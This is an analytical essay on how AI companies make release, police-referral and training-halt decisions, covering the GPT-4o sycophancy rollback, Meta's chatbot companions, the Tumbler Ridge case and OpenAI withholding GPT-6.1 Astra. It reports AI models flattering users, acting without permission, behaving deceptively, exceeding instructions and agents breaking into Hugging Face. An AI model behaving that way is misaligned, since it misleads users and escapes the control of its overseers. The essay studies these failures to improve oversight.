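OpenAI ran several kinds of checks on the update. Automated tests scored its mathematics, coding and conversation. Safety tests, which could block a launch, mostly measured whether a malicious user could do direct harm with it. Experienced staff did "vibe checks", talking to the model to judge how it behaved. Finally, the company gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares people's reactions to two versions of a product.

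None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI's published principles for its models discouraged sycophancy, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but the company had not made that research part of its release process.

A missing test can be an oversight or an executive's choice. A reviewer can tell which only if the specialists wrote down, before any results came in, which tests they considered necessary, how long each would take and what result would stop the release. The reviewer could then identify an override by finding a listed test that nobody ran, or a limit that somebody changed after seeing the result. The specialists should also record exactly which version they tested. OpenAI's update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, and the company believes that together they may have caused the sycophancy.

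A limit also needs a margin for error. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires one, partly because testers may not uncover everything a model can do. Companies often leave no margin. Suppose a company will release a model only if it helps with fewer than 20 percent of dangerous requests, and repeated runs of the test vary by three points either way. A model whose true rate is 21 percent will pass some runs by luck. A manager who keeps asking for another run will eventually get a pass, and the file will show only the passing run unless the specialists record them all.

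### The finding and the recommendation

The specialists should record their finding, meaning what they observed and how sure they are, separately from their recommendation.

Some of OpenAI's testers said GPT-4o's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried more about its changed tone and style. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in the model for a while, but nobody explicitly flagged it during hands-on testing. OpenAI does not mention any tester who asked for a delay.

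Whether the launch was an override is therefore debatable. Willison (2025), commenting on OpenAI's account in his blog, thought the company had overruled the vibe checks on the basis of its automated tests and A/B tests. In favour of his reading, the testers' job was to notice problems that the other checks would miss, and OpenAI says it considered withholding the update because of their comments. But nobody had recommended withholding it, so the company did not reject a recommendation.

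A tester who has a bad feeling about a model can turn it into a recommendation without claiming to have measured anything. For example, the tester might estimate a 30 percent chance of serious complaints within a week of release, and recommend that ten colleagues first spend three days asking the model for personal advice. An executive can accept or refuse the recommendation, and the company can check later whether such feelings tend to predict trouble.

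At this stage, an override usually shows up as a difference between the specialists' report and what the executives read, so the company needs to keep the original report as well as any summary of it.

### The executive decision

The record of the decision should name the person who made it, show that they had read the recommendation, and explain any departure from it. OpenAI wrote only that "we" decided to launch because of the positive signals from users. An outsider can't tell from this whether a senior executive or a product team made the decision, or whether the testers took part.

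According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, developers in safety-critical industries often have to show before a release that they could not reasonably have reduced the risk any further. OpenAI would have struggled to show this for the update, because users already had a working version of GPT-4o that the company could have left in place for another week while its testers worked out what was bothering them.

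Some AI developers now use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. A safety case makes an executive's reasoning easier to challenge, because a critic can point to the step that fails. But it can't rule out a danger that nobody thought of. A safety case for the GPT-4o update could have cited good results from the automated tests without mentioning sycophancy, since OpenAI had no test for it.

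### Why users' approval outweighed the testers' unease

OpenAI asked whether its testers' "subjective flags" alone could justify withholding an update that had favourable user data. This put the burden of proof on the testers, much as Thiokol's engineers had to prove that their boosters would fail.

The users' approval was weaker evidence than it looked. While training the update, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. The company's A/B tests also use these ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. OpenAI acknowledges that such feedback can favour agreeable answers. A flattering model could therefore do well in both training and the A/B tests.

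An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose one update in ten has a serious behavioural problem, and testers feel uneasy about 60 percent of the bad updates and 15 percent of the good ones. Once they feel uneasy, the chance that the update is bad rises from 10 percent to about 31 percent:

(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.15) ≈ 0.31.

If users approve of 90 percent of good updates but only 30 percent of bad ones, a favourable user test lowers the chance that the update is bad from 31 percent back down to about 13 percent, and launching may be sensible. But if the problem is flattery, users may approve of 90 percent of bad updates too, in which case a favourable result leaves the chance at 31 percent. OpenAI seems to have treated the test as though users would approve of far fewer bad updates than good ones.

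OpenAI's shorter initial explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Someone may give an answer a thumbs-up because they enjoy hearing that they are right, then act on its bad advice a week later, but the rating records only their first reaction.

OpenAI's rules also gave the testers little to support an objection. Its safety tests could block a launch, but it used its measures of problems such as deception and hallucination (inventing facts) more to track progress than to block launches. A tester who thought the model had become too agreeable couldn't point to a test it had failed. OpenAI also expected the update to be subtle, and it had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year since the model's launch, so this one may have seemed routine.

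Launching was a reasonable choice because expert taste can be wrong, the product is for users, and OpenAI could withdraw the update. In the example, the testers' unease would be a false alarm 69 percent of the time. But if a short delay would reliably reveal any problem, waiting is better once a bad launch does a little over twice as much harm as a needless delay. A bad launch could easily have been that much worse, because ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time and many asked it for personal advice.

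### The review after launch

OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday, 25 April, and monitored use of the update over the next two days. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

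The correction came quickly, partly because the problem soon became obvious. Harm that takes months to appear, or that a criminal hides, would be harder to catch. Before a launch, a company should therefore write down who will monitor the model, what they will look for and what would make them withdraw it. An override after launch would then be visible, because a warning sign would have reached the agreed level without anyone acting on it.

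OpenAI changed its release process after the episode. It promised to:

- treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and problems of personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence is a proxy measurement or a qualitative judgement and the A/B test looks good;
- add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to hands-on testing;
- sometimes let volunteers try a model before its general release;
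- announce even minor updates and explain their known limitations.

The first promise probably matters most for testers, because it gives their concerns more weight and lets them cite a rule when they object. But it gives them no more power to decide, and OpenAI did not say who would weigh a tester's impression against a favourable measurement, or how many testers would have to share that impression.

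### Earlier disputes at Microsoft, Google and OpenAI

Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint safety board in 2021 to review powerful models before their release, and Microsoft listed GPT-4 among the models the board had reviewed. Yet according to a New Yorker investigation, summarised in Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4, then confirmed it. If the report is right, Microsoft went ahead without waiting for the specialists, and OpenAI's executives had limited control over what their partner did.

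The accounts differ on what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, knew about the test. The Madhyamam article says nobody told OpenAI's leadership at the time. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, says Altman failed to tell his directors about the test. It adds that he told them the joint board had approved three changes to GPT-4, when it had approved only one.

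Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified in 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit over the company's turn towards profit. She said the India launch was a sign that OpenAI was not upholding its safety processes, Courthouse News reported. The judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. OpenAI's reply, reported by Fortune (2024), was that an independent review had found that the directors who briefly dismissed Altman in 2023 were not acting on concerns about product safety. Neither the dismissal of Musk's claims nor that review settles whether Microsoft bypassed the joint board.

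In March 2023, two Google reviewers recommended against releasing the chatbot Bard, the New York Times reported. Its sources said the reviewers' manager, Jen Gennai, removed the recommendation from the risk evaluation and played down the dangers. Gennai replied that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and sent the result to senior leaders, who approved a limited experimental launch. She also said reviewers were not supposed to recommend whether to proceed. A Google representative said the company had released Bard with significant caution. Business Insider's *Two Google employees tried to stop the company from launching Bard* (2023) gives all three accounts.

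Gennai could have both added risks and removed the recommendation. Removing it may have been within the rules if reviewers had no right to make recommendations. But if she did remove it, the senior leaders would have approved the launch without learning that the people who studied the risks opposed it, much as NASA's launch director never heard about the objections to launching Challenger. Comparing the reviewers' draft with the version the leaders received would settle most of the dispute.

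Google had also lowered some of its standards openly. Its leaders declared a "code red" in December 2022, after the success of ChatGPT. Gennai then told her team that a product might be ready to launch with a fairness score of 80 or 85 percent, although child safety still required 100, according to *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation published in Insurance Journal. Lowering a standard in a meeting is easier to defend than changing a finding, because the reviewers know about it and can object.

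Employees told the Washington Post that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests for GPT-4o into a single week to meet its May 2024 launch date. One of them, quoted by Futurism, said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners", but admitted that the launch had been stressful for staff. It had also arranged for evaluators in several cities to be ready to run tests, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to Ayag's summary of the Post's report for the news site Rappler.

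A member of OpenAI's preparedness team said that the team had enough time to finish the tests because it had done practice runs, but that afterwards it said, "Let's not do it again." On this account, the specialists could still reach a judgement by the deadline but had little time to investigate a surprising result.

### Meta's chatbot companions

In January 2026, a New Mexico court made public internal messages from Meta about its chatbot companions, which the company had released in early 2024. The state's attorney general is suing Meta over harm to children on its platforms and obtained the messages for the case. Reuters described them in *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (DZRH News, 2026).

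In the documents, Meta's head of child safety policy, Ravi Sinha, wrote in January 2024 that it was neither advisable nor defensible to let adults create romantic chatbots that portray minors. Antigone Davis, the company's global head of safety, agreed. In March, one employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for parental controls that could turn the chatbots off, but that the leaders of the generative AI group had refused, citing a decision by the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. The same exchange mentioned work on romantic chatbots for users under 18.

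According to a message from February 2024, Zuckerberg wanted to block explicit conversations with at least younger teenagers, and to stop adults from having romantic conversations with chatbots that portray minors. He also wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to let adults have racier conversations, according to a summary of a meeting that month. He wrote none of the documents that the state cited.

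The attorney general alleges that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", rejected its safety staff's recommendations and failed to protect children from sexually exploitative conversations with chatbots.

Meta replied that the state had selected documents to give a misleading picture. Its spokesman said that even these documents showed Zuckerberg giving instructions to keep explicit chatbots from younger users and to prevent adults from creating underage chatbots for romance.

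The answer fits the documents on those two points but doesn't address the parental controls. If the March messages are accurate, Zuckerberg agreed with his specialists about the most extreme uses and overrode them about a safeguard. But the evidence for the override is second-hand. An employee was reporting what other managers had said about his decision, and managers sometimes invoke the chief executive to end an argument. A signed record of the decision and his reasons would have shown whether he made it and what he knew at the time.

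Meta later became more restrictive. In August 2025, Reuters reported that the company's guidelines allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta said the document was a mistake and that it was changing its policies. In January 2026, shortly before the court released the messages, Meta removed teenagers' access to the companions until it had built a new version. These changes suggest Meta eventually saw a need for stronger protection, but they don't establish who rejected the earlier proposals.

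### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model designed to carry out long tasks with little human help, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that in tests the model sometimes carried on without asking permission or used outside tools when this was unsafe. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reported that it also behaved more deceptively than its predecessor.

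The new model did have the advantage of being less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up when a task became difficult. Jain described a trade-off, since a model that persists through obstacles may also go beyond what the user allowed. OpenAI could have launched it because of that improvement, as it had launched the GPT-4o update because users liked it.

Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* that OpenAI had cancelled the release, but Beaumont reported in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* that OpenAI had delayed it. Both could be right, because OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and train it further for later versions, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures*.

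The decision differed from the one about GPT-4o in several ways. The specialists had test results comparing the new model with the old one, so they did not have to rely on a feeling. By then OpenAI had promised to treat deception as a possible reason to block a launch, although it is unclear from the reports whether that promise influenced the decision. The danger was easier to imagine because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer. Waiting was also less of a setback than it might have been, because OpenAI had already begun releasing the previous model, GPT-6 Astra.

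OpenAI was also under heavy outside pressure. The week before, it had paused training its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions. A Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI, and Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop the company from deploying new models without outside safety checks. AI executives were due at the White House the next day. Altman had been calling for the industry to slow down, so a risky launch would have been embarrassing.

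OpenAI had commercial reasons to release the model. Anthropic released a new model, Sonnet 5.5, on the day OpenAI announced its decision, and OpenAI's annual conference for software developers was the next day. A company that cared only about appearances might still have preferred to withhold the model, but doing so would have hurt it commercially.

Outside pressure may have made OpenAI's executives more willing to accept a warning that they might otherwise have set aside. The public accounts can't rule this out, because they don't reveal what the specialists recommended or whether any executive wanted to launch. If the test results are as reported, it seems unlikely that the pressure led OpenAI to withhold a model that its specialists were ready to release. Beaumont also attributes the decision to concerns that the company's own researchers had voiced.

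The release of GPT-6 Astra earlier that month gives some reason to suspect that pressure mattered. Mint reported that the UK's AI Security Institute found this model more likely than two older OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. Its tendency to exceed its authority did not stop OpenAI from releasing it, although the company may not have had the institute's results when it decided. The newer model may have been worse, particularly in how honestly it described its work. But OpenAI's training incident and the pause that followed also happened between the two decisions.

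OpenAI could help answer the question by publishing GPT-6.1 Astra's test results and the limits it set before testing. If the model exceeded a limit that OpenAI had applied to earlier releases, the specialists' standards probably explain the decision. If executives tightened the limit in September, the summer's incidents may have justified the change, but executives could loosen it again after the hearings.

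## Deciding whether to report a user to the police

Some users describe violence to AI models, and the companies have to decide which of these users to report to the police. In June 2025 OpenAI decided not to report a user who killed eight people the following February in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. People suing OpenAI accuse its leaders of overruling staff who wanted to alert the police.

### From an automated flag to a referral

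OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes most of the procedure. Software scans conversations for signs of violence, using blocklists, classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) and more capable reasoning models. Trained reviewers then read each flagged conversation in context and consider the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss it, find that the user broke the company's rules, or pass it on for a deeper investigation. In that investigation, staff assess the risk against structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police when the conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

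The post mentions neither a legal review nor the person who makes the final decision. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave some of this information in a statement quoted in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). He said that the Intelligence and Investigations team and the legal department both report to him, and that they set the standards for referrals and apply them to hard cases.

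A ban needs much less evidence than a referral, because the user only has to have broken the company's rules. But once the company has closed an account, it can no longer see what the user is thinking unless the user comes back and the company notices.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, described the company's handling of the case in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. In June 2025 an automated system flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's account. Human reviewers considered whether she had broken the usage policy and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer her, because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning". Van Rootselaar then opened a second account. OpenAI had a system for catching banned users who return, but it discovered this account only after her name became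 public.

On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before shooting herself. About two dozen other people were injured.

O'Leary wrote her letter on 26 February, two days after Canadian ministers met the company. She said that OpenAI had begun refining its criteria with outside experts several months earlier. Under the new criteria, OpenAI could consider a user an imminent risk even if the user had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. She added that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if the company discovered it today.

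In April Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised in a letter to the town's newspaper. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* quotes him as saying he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*).

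### Who decided against a referral

OpenAI has confirmed the review, the ban and the decision not to report the user to the police. O'Leary did not say who made that decision or what the reviewers had recommended.

The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that about a dozen employees discussed the case, and that some of them saw the messages as a warning of real violence and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police. Two summaries of its report differ on who decided against doing so. *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, published by The Decoder, says management declined, while Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that the dozen staff decided against a referral after debating it. If managers rejected the responsible team's advice, this was an override, but if the group itself decided, a minority of specialists lost an argument with their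 colleagues.

The plaintiffs go further, alleging that the Intelligence and Investigations team concluded that the conversations "posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended alerting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). In complaints filed in September, they also alleged that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy, overruled this recommendation. One complaint attributes the decision to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, or someone under him, and says that Altman ratified it. It makes this claim "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a plaintiff believes but does not claim to know first-hand. Lehane is not a defendant.

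Kwon replied that it was "absolutely false to say Chris Lehane was involved with our original referral decision". He also denied that the investigators report to Lehane, and that political or public relations factors played any part. In the remarks Bond quotes, Kwon does not say whether the investigators recommended a referral or, if they did, who turned it down.

The evidence that some staff wanted a referral is fairly good, since the newspaper's sources and the plaintiffs agree on it and OpenAI's letter is consistent with it. The evidence that leaders rejected the investigators' advice is weaker, and the evidence for the claim about public relations is the weakest. Both sides have a large financial interest in their own version. The investigators' written assessment and the reply to it, if they exist, would probably settle whether leaders overruled the investigators.

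### The lawsuits and the rulings so far

Seven families sued OpenAI and Altman in California in April, alleging negligence and product liability among other claims. According to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge, B.C. lawsuits filed in California court against OpenAI*, they alleged that leaders stayed silent because they feared one warning would oblige the company to report every user its safety team identified as planning violence. That would have required a dedicated team and shown the public how often such users appear. Bond reported that students, teachers and a principal filed 30 more suits on 2 September.

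British Columbia and the local school district also sued, seeking the cost of a new school among other things. OpenAI has said it was protecting the user's privacy. But according to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman for 'aiding and abetting'*, the province said that OpenAI's privacy policy in June 2025 already allowed it to give personal data to authorities to protect the public. If so, the policy allowed OpenAI to report the user but did not require it to, so the outcome depended on the company's own threshold.

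Much of the litigation so far has been about where the cases should be heard and who may see the evidence. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the first seven suits, arguing that British Columbia was a better place to hear them, according to NPR's fuller version of Bond's report. Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* that the company had filed dozens of motions to dismiss by 18 September. The province replied that the most important evidence, including OpenAI's internal review records, was in the United States, according to *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US* (Capriel, 2026).

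On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep most of Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT secret. OpenAI had cited the Canadian police investigation, an American law on stored communications and privacy in British Columbia. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that she rejected all three arguments. No Canadian authority had formally asked for secrecy, the province opposed it, and the press had already reported much of the material. The judge allowed OpenAI to black out only one name and any practical instructions for making weapons, and ordered that the plaintiffs' complaints, otherwise complete, be made public on 8 December.

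That ruling does not decide whether OpenAI was negligent. It should let outsiders judge how alarming the messages were, although they will do so knowing what happened next.

In a separate dispute, British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI in September to produce information about its policies and its exchanges with Van Rootselaar. OpenAI has asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

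### The meeting about ten cases

The Wall Street Journal also described a meeting at OpenAI in the summer of 2025, again from unnamed sources. Staff from investigations, operations, product policy and legal went through about ten cases to decide what the company should refer to the police. At the time it referred roughly 15 to 30 cases a year. According to Mint's summary, the investigators wanted to notify the police far more often. The lawyers argued for more privacy, reportedly echoing views that Altman had expressed inside the company. OpenAI said that reporting too readily could also do harm, for example by distressing a young person and their family when police arrive unannounced.

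Two of the cases involved teenagers. OpenAI reported a high-school student in Tennessee who seemed to be using ChatGPT to plan a school shooting. It did not report one in Texas who spent hours role-playing an attack on his school. He uploaded a map of the building, pictures of himself with a gun and photographs of classmates he wanted to imagine killing. Employees know of no violence by him since.

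Going through real cases with several departments is a sensible way to write a rule, because people who agree on the words "imminent and credible" may disagree about a particular case, such as the boy with a map. If the account is right, though, the lawyers may have been arguing for a position they knew the chief executive held, which would make it harder for the people in the meeting to reach an independent answer.

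### More referrals without better judgement

OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026 that it had made over 200 law enforcement referrals in the third quarter (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The earlier figure works out at four to eight a quarter, so the number has grown at least 25-fold if both figures count the same thing. They may not, since the earlier figure came from a newspaper's sources and the later one from the company.

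Even a real increase of that size would not show that OpenAI had become better at recognising dangerous people. Suppose reviewers rank 1,000 worrying users in order of danger, and the company reports the top 5. If it reported the top 200 from the same list instead, it would probably catch more attackers and would certainly send the police to more harmless people, but the reviewers' judgement would be the same. Better judgement would mean catching more attackers for the same number of needless reports. To measure that, an outsider would need to know how many referrals were justified and how many attackers the company missed.

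OpenAI gave neither number. Rijo found that it also did not say how many users the referrals concerned, which countries received them, or how many led to arrests. The company said that its referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to two news reports. In one, OpenAI passed information to the FBI about a Brazilian farmer whom police accused of planning to kill his young son. A court has ordered him to stay away from the boy. His lawyer denies his guilt and says that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. He left custody on 13 August after 54 days, so he was arrested around 20 June, before the quarter that OpenAI was describing.

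Two figures on OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page are easy to confuse with these. The 28 emergency requests from governments in the first half of 2026 are cases in which the authorities approached the company. The 126,597 reports to an American clearing house for child exploitation are separate from referrals about violence.

OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027. It has not committed itself to publishing error rates.

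### Calculating a threshold

The rule "refer when the risk is credible" doesn't specify how large the risk must be. A simple calculation gives a threshold that depends on how bad it would be to report a harmless user and how bad it would be to fail to report a dangerous one.

Let p be the probability that the user will really attack. Let C be the harm of a needless report, H the harm of the attack, and s the chance that a report would prevent it. If the company reports everyone like this user, it needlessly harms a share 1 − p of them, at an average cost of (1 − p)C. If it reports nobody, it gives up an average benefit of psH. Reporting is better when

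psH > (1 − p)C,

which is the same as

p > C/(C + sH).

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured these harms on a common scale. If C is 1 and sH is 500, the threshold is 1/501, or about 0.2 percent. If sH is 20 instead, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8 percent. Someone who sets sH at 500 will therefore report a user who has a 1 percent chance of attacking, and someone who sets it at 20 won't, even though they agree on the chance of an attack.

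Their disagreement may be about values or about facts. If both believe that a report has a 50 percent chance of preventing the attack, the first must think the attack 1,000 times as bad as a needless report and the second only 40 times, which is a difference in values. But they might both think it 1,000 times as bad and still have the same two thresholds, if the first believes a report has a 50 percent chance of preventing the attack and the second believes it has only a 2 percent chance. More evidence, such as a study of what police found when they followed up earlier referrals, could settle that factual dispute.

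The calculation leaves out gentler options. In autumn 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls that let it notify parents when a teenager shows signs of acute distress. It also planned to let adults name a trusted contact. A call to a parent usually does less harm than a visit from armed police, so it could be justified when the risk is lower. But it could also alert an abusive parent or give an attacker time to hide a weapon.

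### The case for restraint

The main argument for caution is the number of users. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a company has 500 million users and 50 of them are planning an attack. The software flags 45 of the 50, but it also flags one in 10,000 of the other users, or about 50,000 harmless people. Fewer than one in 1,000 flagged users is then dangerous, which is below even the lower of the two thresholds.

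Human review greatly improves these odds. If reviewers forward 36 of the 45 attackers and 1,000 of the harmless users, about 3.5 percent of the people forwarded are attackers. Someone with a threshold of 0.2 percent would report all 1,036 people, while someone with a threshold of 4.8 percent would investigate further. If a deeper investigation leaves 27 attackers and 100 harmless users, the share of attackers rises to about 21 percent and both people would report everyone who remains, but the company will have missed 23 of the 50 attackers.

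Needless reports can do harm beyond the armed visits and the loss of privacy. People with violent thoughts may stop talking about them, including to a system that could have directed them to help. Many weak reports could also reduce s, because police who have found nothing at the last 50 addresses are likely to take less care at the next one.

Reviewing users' chats is also contentious. Two users have filed a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI misled them about privacy while "strangers" at other companies read millions of conversations, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. OpenAI also faces lawsuits for reporting too little to the police.

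Investigators may underestimate the harm that reporting a user can cause. They spend their days reading the most frightening conversations, and everyone will remember if they fail to report someone who later carries out an attack. They seldom meet the families police visit because of their reports.

### The case for the investigators' authority

Investigators have read the user's conversations, while a senior manager who hears a short summary can't easily tell a detailed fantasy from a rehearsal for an attack. The difference may lie in a small detail, such as a switch from an imaginary school to a real one. Investigators also see enough cases to compare one user with another, unlike an executive who sees two a year.

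Urgency is another reason to leave the decision with the specialists. If a user says that an attack is planned for tomorrow morning, waiting for a busy executive makes a report less likely to help.

Executives also have a conflict of interest, but it affects the general rule for reporting users more than the decision in a single case. One call to the police barely affects OpenAI's business. A rule that produces thousands of calls requires staff, drives away users who want privacy, and reveals how many people discuss killing with the product. The precedent that the April plaintiffs describe is a motive of this kind, though they have not proved that it influenced anyone. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told NPR that the only people looking at safety systems are those who make money from them. His criticism applies most strongly to the choice of threshold for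 reporting.

### Judging the decision without hindsight

Knowing now that Van Rootselaar was dangerous makes her messages look like a clearer warning than they may have seemed in June 2025. In the invented example, about 96 or 97 of every 100 users who reach the deeper investigation never attack anyone. A reviewer who dismisses one of these users is therefore usually right, but newspapers will report only the cases where the reviewer was wrong.

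In the Texas case, the boy with the map and the gun looked, from the reported details, at least as alarming as a user who described shootings over several days. Leaders reportedly declined to report either of them. If the boy had been the one to attack, people would now be asking why OpenAI ignored his map. As far as employees know, he has not attacked anyone, but that doesn't show OpenAI was right not to report him, since a report is worth making even when the risk is far below 50 percent.

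Another possibility is that OpenAI correctly applied a bad rule to Van Rootselaar. The attack came eight months after the ban, so a reviewer who looked for an "imminent" plan in June might have been right to find none. Imminence is a good reason to call the police quickly. But a later attack is no less deadly, so the lack of an imminent plan is a poor reason to do nothing, particularly if the company is about to ban the user and lose sight of them.

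O'Leary's statement that OpenAI would refer the same account today supports this reading, because she attributed the different result to the new criteria. But she was writing after eight deaths, when the company could hardly have told the ministers that it would stay silent again. A fairer test would be to show the June 2025 conversations to reviewers who had never heard of the case, mixed in with conversations from users who did no harm. The publicity has probably made that impossible, but OpenAI could still run the test with cases that never reached the news.

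Nobody can say whether a referral would have saved the victims. The police might have found a weapon, or they might have spoken to a polite teenager and left. This uncertainty lowers s, the chance that a report prevents an attack, and so raises the level of risk at which the company should call the police, but a call may still be justified. For example, if an attack is 1,000 times as bad as a needless report, and a report has a one in ten chance of preventing it, the company should report anyone whose risk of carrying out an attack exceeds about 1 percent.

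### Who should set the rule and who should apply it

The two parts of the threshold calculation suggest dividing the work between executives and specialists. Executives can properly decide how bad a needless report is compared with an attack, because that is a question of values, provided that they decide in advance and answer to the board for the decision. Specialists should judge how likely a particular user is to attack, because they are trained to do so.

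| Question | Who should settle it | When |
|---|---|---|
| How much risk justifies a report, given the harm on each side? | Executives, after hearing investigators, lawyers and outside experts | Before the case arises |
| How likely is this user to attack? | Investigators | In each case |
| How likely is a report to help? | Investigators, using what the police tell them about past referrals | In each case |
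| Does the law allow or require disclosure? | Lawyers | In each case, within hours |
| Should the threshold change? | Executives | For later cases only |

Under this division, a lawyer could block a referral because it would be illegal, but not because the lawyer thinks privacy should count for more than it does under the rule. An executive who thought the investigators were reporting too many people could raise the threshold for all future cases. But rejecting a single referral to protect the user's privacy would be an override, since the rule already accounts for privacy. The override might still be justified if the executive knew something relevant, such as that the police had already visited the user.

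Few investigators can reliably tell a 1 percent risk from a 3 percent one. Executives could therefore express the threshold through examples, marking a few dozen old cases "refer" or "do not refer" and explaining why in each case. Investigators would then judge which of those cases a new one most resembles. If they disagreed, the lead investigator would decide, since sending every disagreement to the executives would return the hardest cases to them.

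OpenAI may already work in something like this way. Kwon says investigators and lawyers define and apply the standards together, which leaves it unclear where a lawyer's legal advice ends and a preference for privacy begins. The company has published the phrase "imminent and credible" but not the structured criteria behind it. It has a fair reason to keep some details private, because someone planning an attack could use them to avoid detection. But it could still publish roughly how much risk it thinks justifies calling the police without revealing how it recognises that risk.

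## Deciding whether to halt training or testing

A company can usually take another week to decide whether to release a model, but staff who see an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own with software tools) breaking into another company's computers may have only minutes to decide whether to stop it. The agent continues while they confirm what is happening.

A halt also sets a company back immediately. When OpenAI took an internal model offline in 2026, an employee who posts as roon said the company had withdrawn a well-loved system even though this slowed its own progress (quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*).

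Nobody sees the harm that a halt prevents. Specialists who block a release can keep testing the model and may eventually show that they were right, but stopping a run early may leave no visible result except a delay. Suppose each of ten alarms has a 5 percent chance of being real. A manager who ignores all ten still has about a 60 percent chance of avoiding harm. If no harm occurs, that manager will look better than a colleague who stopped ten runs.

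### The warnings before the attack on Hugging Face

Months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two of the company's employees warned about poor monitoring during tests, and top executives told them that the release schedule came first. The New York Times report presents this exchange as part of a pattern. Employees said that staff had raised concerns about testing for months and had also asked about weaknesses in the kind of software the company used to manage day-to-day safety. They said the company brushed the questions aside or acted too slowly each time.

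The newspaper did not name the executives who replied. Employees told it that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the daily decisions about security, and that Sam Altman was not closely involved. Whether the reply was an override depends partly on Stuckey's position. If he agreed with it, the company's most senior security specialist had favored keeping to the schedule, and the two employees had lost an argument to a specialist in their own field.

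OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company was committed to safety, took every security concern seriously and had internal channels for reporting safety issues. He acknowledged "a need to move faster" and said OpenAI had slowed some of its development. He neither confirms nor denies the email exchange in the remarks the newspaper quotes. The newspaper says it saw the messages, but it is suing OpenAI over copyright, so its account should be treated with some care.

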